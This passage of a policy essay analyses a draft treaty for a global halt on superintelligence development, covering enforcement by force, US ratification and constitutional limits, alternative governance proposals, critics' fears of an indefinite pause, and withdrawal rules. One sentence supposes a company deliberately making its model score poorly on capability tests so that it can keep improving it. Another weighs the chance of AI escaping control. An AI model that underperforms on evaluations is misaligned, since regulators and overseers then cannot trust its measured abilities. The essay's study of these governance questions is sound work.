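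The draft's rules on force are harder to authorise because they also apply to countries that have not signed. If a member had credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, was trying to build superintelligence, that member could respond with sabotage or air strikes, normally after trying sanctions. It would have to publish its reasons and end the attack once the project stopped. The council would then review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

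Scher and colleagues base the use of force on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter describes that right as a response to an armed attack. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, every member of the Security Council, including the United States, voted to condemn the strike. Members of an AI agreement could promise not to complain about one another's strikes, but they could not waive the rights of a country that never joined. The Security Council could authorise force against that country unless one of its five permanent members vetoed it.

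### What the United States would need

Two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty. If all 100 voted and the 56 Democrats were in favour, the president would still need 11 Republicans. He could instead ask both houses of Congress to approve the agreement by simple majorities, as President Nixon did in 1972 for a five-year freeze on nuclear missile launchers.

Senate approval of the treaty alone would probably not stop Larkfield from training a model. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), José Medellín, a Mexican prisoner on death row, relied on an International Court of Justice ruling that the United States had violated a treaty by not telling him he could contact his consulate. President George W. Bush told state courts to give effect to the ruling. The Supreme Court decided that judges could not enforce it without a law from Congress and that the president could not change this by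 himself, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

Congress would therefore have to pass its own ban, with penalties, a chip register and an agency to run it. Scher and colleagues point out that Congress has passed laws to carry out other agreements. It passed one for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, and it amended the Clean Air Act after the United States joined the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

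A later dispute over the Montreal Protocol bears on the draft's adjustable limits. Environmentalists asked the federal appeals court in Washington to enforce a decision by the protocol's members about methyl bromide, a pesticide. The court refused in 2006. It considered the decision a political commitment and warned that treating it as binding law would raise serious constitutional doubts about handing lawmaking to an international body.

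If the director-general halved the training limit, Larkfield could probably ignore the change until an American authority adopted it. Congress could tell the Commerce Department to adopt such changes by rule. An American official would then be answerable in American courts for each change, but the department would have to act within days because an emergency change lasts only 30 days.

Inspections would raise a similar difficulty. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required officials to get a criminal search warrant before any short-notice inspection that the site's owner refused. The AI draft allows only 24 hours between the council's decision and entry. A judge might need longer, and might not accept a tip from Chinese intelligence as probable cause.

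A treaty also cannot override the Constitution. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court ruled that an agreement with Britain could not deprive an American woman of a jury trial for killing her husband at an air base there. The draft's ban on teaching and publishing certain research would therefore face the same free-speech objections as any other prior restraint, and it restricts speech much more directly than a limit on training runs does.

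The president could probably leave the agreement without Congress's approval. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit by members of Congress against President Carter, who had ended a defence treaty with Taiwan on his own authority. The domestic law would stay in force until Congress repealed it, so American companies might still have to obey a halt after the United States had left the agreement.

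### A halt for everyone, or for everyone but one

OpenAI's 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence* described two ways to coordinate the development of superintelligence. Governments could set up one project for the leading developers to join, or everyone could agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improves each year, with a new agency to support the limit. This agency would inspect systems, test them against safety standards and restrict how widely companies deploy them. OpenAI wanted it to concentrate on threats to human survival and let individual countries decide matters such as what an AI may say.

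A yearly limit would slow companies without stopping them, but someone would have to measure each model's capability. Larkfield would have a reason to make its model do badly on the tests so that it could keep improving the model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) avoided most of this problem by proposing a moratorium based on the amount of computing used in training, as the institute's draft does now.

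Also in 2023, Jason Hausenloy and two colleagues developed the single-project idea by proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium, the only institution in the world that would be allowed to build advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits, so governments might accept a ban on their own companies more readily than a complete halt. But the consortium would have full control of the most capable systems, and the ban would prevent anyone else from catching up.

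The institute prefers a global halt to a national project in which the United States would build the most advanced AI first and use it to control what other countries develop. A national project would have to stay ahead of China, protect its models from theft, avoid a war with countries that feared American domination, make the AI safe, and prevent anyone in the government from using it to seize power. If it had an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each of these five tasks, it would have only a 59% chance of succeeding at all of them. The national project's main practical advantage is that the United States could start it without China's consent.

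The halt and a national or joint project differ most in what a corrupt official could take. Under the halt, he could take a copy of a model weaker than those the public already uses, while a project would let him take one that nobody else could match. He could still abuse the halt, for example by shutting down a rival's data centre, but he would not have a superhuman system to help him.

That difference might disappear when the halt ends. Scher and colleagues list several possible conditions for lifting it, including the creation of a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. By then the technical body would have the world's best records of chips and researchers, so governments might well ask it to run the project. A treaty could prevent this by barring the technical body from building advanced AI and requiring a separate treaty for any such project.

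### Why a pause might never end

In *AI pause regs look risky*, the economist Robin Hanson objects to the word "pause" because it suggests that researchers will soon find reliable ways to control AI. He sees little reason to expect that, so if the rules last as long as regulators remain worried, they could last a very long time.

He also expects them to spread. By his estimate, the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years. At that rate, work that costs $100 million today would cost $100,000 in three years, and thousands more organisations could afford it. To keep controlling the same level of ability, a regulator would have to supervise all of them. Since no clear line separates AI from other software, Hanson fears the regulator would end up overseeing most computing, with enough power over governments to amount to a world government.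 He adds that people mostly learn to control things by trying to control examples of them, so a ban on powerful AI could delay the knowledge needed to end the ban.

The draft's limits on research partly answer him. If nobody may look for cheaper training methods, costs should fall more slowly, and inspectors would have less reason to move from data centres to home computers. But supervising researchers is already the kind of expansion he predicts. The draft also leaves room to restrict other approaches to AI, including ones that need little computing power.

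Matthew Barnett fears that governments might extend a temporary pause until it becomes permanent. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he cites Germany, which suspended some of its nuclear plants for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Parliament then voted to phase out nuclear power, and the last reactors closed in 2023. Barnett also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation that a delay of more than 10 million years could be justified if it lowered the risk to humanity's survival by one percentage point. An official who reasoned this way would almost never see a good time to end a pause.

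Barnett divides earlier moratoriums into those that scientists and officials soon lifted, such as the 1974 pause on combining DNA from different organisms, and those that became lasting bans, such as the ones on human cloning. He puts the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests in the second group, although the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground. France and China never joined the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively. This example suggests that a pause can also fail because important countries stay out or stop observing it.

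In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose doubts that governments could ever establish an effective global pause. She thinks that if they did, the machinery needed to enforce it would make a permanent worldwide tyranny unacceptably likely.

### Expiry dates and the right to leave

The draft treaty has no expiry date, though adding one would be the obvious reply to Barnett. The conditions for lifting the halt appear only in the accompanying paper, so they would not bind anyone. Member states would review the agreement every three years, but it would continue whatever they concluded. Ending the halt would require an amendment, so either the United States or China could prolong it indefinitely by refusing to approve one.

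An expiry date would force governments to decide again, but they might extend the halt. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Every government would also know the expiry date in advance and could have its chips and engineers ready by then. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might also be too short.

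Treaties can also set end dates for some powers and not others. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of nuclear missiles permanently but allowed inspections for only 13 years. Inspections under an AI halt could not safely stop while the ban continued, but the research restrictions, which intrude most on ordinary people, could expire every few years unless legislatures voted to renew them.

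The right to leave would give most members little protection. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and let the others remove or disable its registered chips and chip-making equipment. After leaving, it could still face air strikes if it tried to build superintelligence. The removal rule has a good reason, since a country might otherwise join, collect hardware and then quit. But a government that objected to an amendment would have to choose between accepting it and losing its AI industry.

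The drafters' main reply to the concern that a halt could lead to tyranny is that the present course is more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. That prospect should worry anyone who fears concentrated power, though the argument is less convincing to people who expect several companies to keep pace with one another. Much of the disagreement is about probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of AI escaping control at 2%, and the chance of an enforced halt producing a lasting tyranny at 30%, will reject the treaty. If those estimates were 50% and 5%, the same person would probably support it.

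### Strong enough to work, too weak to abuse

The draft may be too weak to stop its two most important members. A short-notice inspection needs the council's unanimous approval, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a much larger council votes against it within 12 hours. The AI draft relies instead on American and Chinese spies, who might discover a secret project but could not settle a public dispute about it.

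Keeping the chips in working order also leaves little time to react if a government breaks the treaty. A government that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because the chips can also run useful existing models. They mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters. These would make such a violation harder, but either government could use them to damage the other's economy during an unrelated dispute.

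Some of the powers that are easy to abuse do little to maintain the halt. Governments could replace case-by-case approval with one lower limit for everyone, though this would block some harmless research. Inspectors could test models on site without taking copies. The draft lets only governments raise disputes, but the treaty could also let companies and researchers challenge decisions before an independent tribunal. In 2001 a UN committee listed the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets without a hearing. The EU's highest court annulled the freeze in 2008 because he had been unable to defend himself. The next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such listings.

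The remaining powers are harder to give up, because officials can't find a hidden project unless they can trace chips, enter buildings against the owner's wishes and question people who know how to train models. A government could use the same powers against its critics. The draft also lets a researcher's own government oversee interviews with foreign inspectors. That rule is meant to prevent mistreatment, but a frightened researcher is unlikely to report a secret laboratory in front of an official from the government that runs it.
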